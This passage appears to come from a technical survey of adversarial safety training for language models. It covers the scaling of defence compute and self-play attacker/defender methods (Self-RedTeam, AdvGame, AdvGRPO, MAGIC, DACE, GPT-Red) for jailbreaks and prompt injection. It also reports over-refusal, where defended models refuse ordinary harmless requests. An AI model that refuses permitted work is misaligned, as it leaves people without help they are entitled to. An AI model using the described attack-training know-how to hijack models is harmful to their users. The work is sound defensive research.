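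Scores on standard knowledge tests barely reflect the problem. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the Zephyr model with T recalculated dropped only from 58.2% to 56.5%, and the Llama 3 model from 64.2% to 63.6%. A model only has to choose among given answers on MMLU, so it can score well even if it refuses many ordinary requests. These runs would therefore look successful in a training log that tracks only attack success and MMLU.

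A high harmless score doesn't guarantee good writing either. After CAT, Mistral's harmless score stayed at 100% in Zhang's tests, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 91% to 16% in Fu and Wang's experiments. The results aren't directly comparable because the two groups used different versions of Mistral and different training settings. Still, the 40 simple questions behind the harmless score can show whether a model answers at all, but not whether its answers to harder requests have become worse.

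These failures resemble those of the stalled image classifiers more than catastrophic overfitting, because in both cases a model can lower its adversarial loss by responding less to its input. The remedies are also similar. Training on ordinary data and penalizing changes to the original model serve much the same purpose as the clean-image term in TRADES. Fu and Wang use ten attack steps and Duddu and He use eight, so their experiments don't show whether single-step training on embeddings would suddenly collapse as FGSM training does.

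### How defence compute grows with model size

Larger models take more computation per attack step but may need fewer examples to become robust. Howe and colleagues (2024) measured both effects by training eight sizes of Pythia, a family of language models that all learned from the same text, against GCG. The models were classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, so the attacks aimed to produce a wrong label rather than a harmful answer. They found that larger models learned robustness from fewer examples, but extra compute helped attackers more than it helped adversarial training.

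Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed their published data to find how much compute it takes to bring GCG's success rate on the spam task down to 10%. This single-author preprint follows a plan that Canale registered before looking at the outcomes. The sizes ranged from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs each. For a model with N parameters, the compute grew as

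$$C \propto N^{0.60}$$

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large would need about four times as much defence compute. Pretraining on a fixed amount of text takes ten times as much, so defence becomes a smaller share of the total. It fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The number of training examples fell as N^−0.42, which agrees with the main result, because compute per example grows roughly in proportion to N.

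The exponent was lower on three other tasks, at 0.35, 0.40 and 0.49. It stayed between 0.47 and 0.60 when Canale changed the target to 5% or 20%, or used a shorter test attack.

The training recipe is the main weakness. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5, and strengthened the attack gradually over those rounds. Small models therefore spent longer on weak attacks, which probably inflated the estimate of the compute they need and made that compute appear to grow too slowly with model size. Among the four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, the exponent was 0.25, but its interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87. There is also weak evidence that the compute needed rises faster at larger sizes (p = 0.06). The data don't support extending the formula to a chatbot with hundreds of billions of parameters, since both the size and the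 task lie outside their range.

The attack used in training mattered more than the amount of compute. Howe and colleagues also trained models against RandomToken, a weaker attack that tries random tokens. None of these models, whatever their size, brought GCG's success rate down to the 10% target. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. Longer training might have lowered them further, but no amount of compute in the measured range made up for the weak attack.

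## Can training stay stable when the attacker is also learning?

A GCG search starts from scratch for every prompt. In self-play training, a language model learns to write the attacks while another model, or the same one in a second role, learns to resist them. Writing an attack takes a single generation instead of thousands of forward passes, and what the attacker learns from one request helps with the next. But the strength of the attacks now depends on the attacker's training. If the attacker gets worse, the defender scores better even though it has learned nothing, much as accuracy against FGSM attacks rises during catastrophic overfitting.

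### The loop and its rewards

In Self-RedTeam, first released in June 2025, one model plays both roles. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. The code draws a plain request from a dataset. Half of the requests are harmful and half are harmless.
2. The model, instructed to act as the attacker, rewrites the request. A harmful request should look innocent but keep its intent, and a harmless one should look suspicious.
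3. The model, now instructed to act as the defender, answers the rewritten request. Neither role sees the other's reasoning.
4. A separate classifier judges whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
5. Reinforcement learning makes texts that scored above average for their role more likely, and the others less likely.

The defender gains or loses a fixed amount depending on whether its answer is harmless, and another depending on whether it was right to refuse or comply. The attacker gets the opposite. If both amounts are 1, these are the defender's rewards:

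| Request, as judged by the classifier | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless | 0 | +2 | 0 |

Because some requests are harmless, the defender can't win by refusing everything. Both roles also earn a reward for following the required format, and the attacker earns another for not changing whether a request is harmful.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

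Liu and colleagues prove that the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The proof assumes that an unsafe answer scores −1 and a refusal scores at least 0. If one prompt still produced an unsafe answer, the attacker could send it every time and keep the defender's score at −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the game would not be in equilibrium.

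"Safe" here means safe according to the classifier. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, or that the model will be useful if it does. For example, if no answer to some prompt scores above 0, an attacker who always sends that prompt and a defender who refuses everything are in equilibrium.

To rule out a defender that refuses everything, Liu and colleagues restrict the game to defenders that answer harmless requests, and write that the theorem still applies unchanged. But their proof relies on the defender that this restriction excludes. A repaired proof would need a defender that refuses every harmful request and safely answers every harmless one, and it is unclear whether a network can do that.

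The training rewards also differ from those in the theorem. When the amounts are equal and the classifier mistakes a request for a harmless one, a harmful answer scores 0, the same as a refusal.

### Two moving targets

Each side trains against an opponent that is changing too, and this can prevent convergence even in a very simple game. Let the attacker choose a number a and the defender a number d. The defender's reward is the product ad, and the attacker's is −ad. The equilibrium is a = d = 0. If both follow their gradients with step size η, the updates are

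$$a \leftarrow a-\eta d, \qquad d \leftarrow d+\eta a$$

Each joint update multiplies a² + d², the squared distance from the equilibrium, by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the two players circle the equilibrium and are 64% further from it after 100 updates. If they take turns, so that the defender responds to the attacker's new value, they still circle but don't keep moving outwards. If they update simultaneously but each update also shrinks both numbers by 1%, the distance falls by 39% over 100 updates.

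Language-model training uses similar remedies. Self-RedTeam penalises departures from the original model, and this penalty acts like the shrinking in this example. *MAGIC* (2026) trains separate attacker and defender models and freezes one while updating the other. Its successor, *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), does the same.

AdvGame, a method from Meta, updates the attacker and defender together but makes each one's opponent change more slowly. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, do this by generating the training attacks and answers with moving averages of the two models' weights. They also avoid exactly opposed rewards, which would let an attacker win by making the defender write gibberish. Their attacker is instead rewarded when the defender complies with harmful requests or answers harmless ones evasively.

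Training each side for longer before switching may not matter much. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, a Microsoft method that switches between training the attacker and the defender every ten steps. Attack success on WildJailbreak, a large collection of jailbreak prompts, was 21.8% with this schedule and 22.9% when the switch came at every step. That difference is smaller than the variation of five to seven points across the three seeds run for each version.

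### When all eight attempts get the same reward

Many of these methods use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which makes several attempts at the same request and compares each reward r with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

A positive A makes an attempt more likely in future, and a negative A makes it less likely. Suppose the attacker makes eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If one succeeds, μ is 0.125 and σ is 0.33, so A is +2.65 for the success and −0.38 for each failure. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every A is 0 and the attacker learns nothing from the group.

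| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Share of groups with eight identical rewards |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 2% | 85% |
| 1% | 92% |

An attacker that falls behind gets less and less to learn from. The defender also has less to learn from, because eight safe answers to a weak attack all earn the same reward. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the defender dominates when both models start untrained, since deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones.

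They therefore train the attacker alone first. Without this head start, average attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1%, where a higher rate means a weaker defender. The three runs without the head start had a standard deviation of 17 points, so the difference is only about one standard error. Attack success also rose on the other three attack benchmarks, which makes it more likely that the head start really helps.

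How easily the signal disappears depends on what each attempt is compared with:

| Method | Models | Update rule | Comparison for each attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One in both roles | REINFORCE++ | All attempts in the same role across the batch |
| AdvGame | Two | Online DPO | One other attempt |
| AdvGRPO | Two | GRPO, with each type of reward normalised separately | Other attempts at the same request |
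| MAGIC and DACE | Two | GRPO | Other attempts at the same request |

Paulus and colleagues imply that Self-RedTeam uses GRPO, but its own paper specifies REINFORCE++ with one attempt per prompt. This setup compares rewards across the batch, which leaves some signal unless all the rewards are the same. But an attempt can score above average just because its request was easy.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of texts. In AdvGame, a judge model picks the better of two attacks, so there is usually a winner even when both fail. If the two are equally bad, the judge's choice is mostly noise.

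AdvGRPO uses scores between 0 and 1, which makes exact ties less common, and scores the quality of the attack prompt separately. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can magnify tiny differences between graded scores. If seven attempts score 0.50 and one scores 0.51, the last gets an advantage of about +2.65, practically the same as a single success among seven failures. A small error by the judge can therefore strongly affect the update.

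The results don't show which update rule is best. Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable, while Bullwinkel and colleagues reported stable runs with it. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against AdvGame's defender and 21.2% against the best AdvGRPO defender. But AdvGame's defender complied with only 81.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test of excessive refusal, compared with 93.6% for AdvGRPO's. The AdvGame figures come from the AdvGame paper, and the two methods differ in much more than their update rules.

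### When the attacker keeps repeating itself

Reinforcement learning rewards an attacker for finding one pattern that works and using it everywhere. To measure this, Liu and colleagues compared an attacker trained against a fixed defender with one trained in self-play. They used GPT-4o to sort about 250 attacks from each into 35 known tactics.

| | Fixed defender | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common tactic | 86.3% | 29.8% |
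| Entropy H of the tactics, in bits | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Effective number of tactics, 2^H | 1.9 | 4.6 |

The effective number of tactics is how many equally common tactics would give the same entropy as the observed mix. Self-play clearly reduced repetition, but five tactics still made up 99% of the attacks.

The paper has weaker evidence that these attacks are also new. It reports that the original model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, was 8.62 on attacks from the attacker trained against a fixed defender and 24.74 on those from self-play. The appendix, however, lists 8.62 as the perplexity for the original model's own attacks. A model usually predicts its own writing well, so higher perplexity on another model's text doesn't show that the tactics are new.

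Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attackers settled on a narrow set of approaches even though the opponent was changing. They tried two remedies that encourage varied token choices, which an attacker can produce by rewording the same idea. One increased diversity slightly but was hard to tune, and the other kept token choices varied without changing the dominant approach.

DACE rewards variety in the approach itself. It sorts attacks into 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles, and keeps an archive of successful attacks. A new attack earns a bonus according to how much it would raise the archive's entropy:

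$$R_{\text{div}} = \max\left(0,\;\frac{\text{entropy gained by adding this attack}}{\text{largest gain possible from any one attack}}\right)$$

For example, suppose four cells hold 8, 1, 1 and 0 attacks. An attack in the empty cell gets a bonus of 1, one in a cell with a single attack gets 0.49, and one in the crowded cell gets nothing. Failed attacks get half the bonus, so the attacker can still learn from a group in which every attack fails if the attacks fall into different cells.

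Yu and colleagues report that DACE's attacker used 88% of the cells late in training, compared with 46% for MAGIC's. But the entropy of cell use was almost the same, at 3.46 and 3.38 (natural log), which is equivalent to using about 32 and 29 cells equally often. DACE's attacker reached many more cells but used most of them rarely. It also labels its own attacks and earns the bonus from those labels, whereas the researchers labelled MAGIC's attacks afterwards.

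The difference in attack strength is much clearer. The table shows average success against four models that neither attacker had trained against:

| Attacker | Before training | Step 150 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 33.5% | 43.9% | 14.3% |
| DACE | 33.5% | 63.5% | 67.7% |

MAGIC's attacker ended up weaker than the untrained model, possibly because it lost its training signal as the defender improved. The success rates alone aren't enough to confirm this explanation, and they come from DACE's own developers.

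As the attacker changes, the defender may forget how to resist older attacks. DACE therefore mixes old attacks from the archive into the defender's training. It estimates each attack's current chance of success as (1 + s)/(2 + s + f), where s and f are its past successes and failures. A new attack with one success starts at 2/3, and one refusal lowers the estimate to 1/2. Each result counts for less with every round. The method favours attacks with high estimates but sometimes replays uncertain ones, so a single lucky refusal doesn't remove a dangerous attack from training.

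In Yu's tests, attackers from earlier rounds succeeded against later defenders at most 1.9% of the time. The later defenders in this run could still resist earlier attackers, but these tests alone don't show that the archive was the reason.

### Does a live attacker produce a better defender?

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training only the defender on a fixed set of requests. Both versions also trained on ordinary examples to preserve the quality of their answers. The table gives attack success rates on four sets of adversarial prompts:

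| Model | WildGuardTest, fixed → self-play | WildJailbreak, fixed → self-play | DAN, fixed → self-play | HarmBench, fixed → self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.0% → 24.5% | 65.5% → 53.9% | 32.8% → 33.0% | 19.3% → 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.2% → 17.9% | 56.6% → 48.9% | 21.4% → 22.2% | 15.9% → 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.2% → 8.0% | 50.5% → 37.2% | 10.4% → 10.6% | 8.4% → 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2% → 9.4% | 25.9% → 21.4% | 23.0% → 23.9% | 13.7% → 14.4% |

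The largest gains are on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the plain requests for training. On DAN, a set of human-written jailbreaks, self-play did not help any of the four models. When the ordinary examples were left out of training, self-play beat fixed training on all four tests for every Qwen model. But the 14-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score fell from 37% to 21%, so its answers to ordinary requests became much worse.

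The fixed training set seems to contain only requests that no attacker has rewritten, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of training against a learning attacker from the benefit of training on any rewritten requests.

OpenAI made a comparison closer to this question while developing GPT-Red, an attacker for testing and training its own models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on prompt injection, in which text that a model reads, such as a web page, contains instructions meant to hijack the model. The attacker can test drafts on the defender before submitting an attack, and it receives no reward for an attack that breaks the rules of the exercise. The defender gets its reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task.

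Both sides start from strong reasoning models, which should reduce the risk of a weak attacker falling behind at the outset. For the controlled experiments, the attacker was an internal model trained only to be helpful, and the defender was a smaller GPT-5-series model. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker:

- a frozen model that wrote attacks from instructions
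- a frozen model that could also test and revise its attacks
- an attacker that learned through self-play.

The defender facing the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust on held-out tests of direct prompt injection, where the attack is in a chat message. Later versions of the attacker also did better against almost all versions of the defender, both earlier and later. However, neither frozen attacker had been trained for the task. Testing an attacker trained in self-play and then frozen would show whether the attacker needs to keep learning while the defender trains or only needs to be strong.

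Wallace and colleagues found that self-play with a single defender often led the attacker to repeat a narrow range of attacks. They report that training against many defenders with different weaknesses encouraged more varied attacks. In one test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each. They also say that attackers trained without a learning defender succeeded mainly against their own opponent and were more likely to repeat themselves, but they don't show the data. The same kind of repetition appeared in the Self-RedTeam experiments, which used much smaller models.

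OpenAI then used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. In the hardest category of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. These are the developer's own results, and the two models differ in more than their adversarial training, so the whole gain can't be attributed to self-play. GPT-Red also generated the test attacks in that category, which makes them less independent of the training than a fixed set of human-written attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted all of the human-written attacks after the team corrected one grading error.

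Wallace and colleagues say only that GPT-Red used roughly as much compute as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. They call it the largest published safety training run of its kind. Self-RedTeam's experiments need far less, about two to four hours on four H200 GPUs. Self-play increased training time by 44–47% over fixed training, because the model also has to write attacks and learn from them. When both versions also trained on ordinary examples, self-play took 15% longer for Qwen2.5-7B and almost the same time for Llama-3.1-8B.
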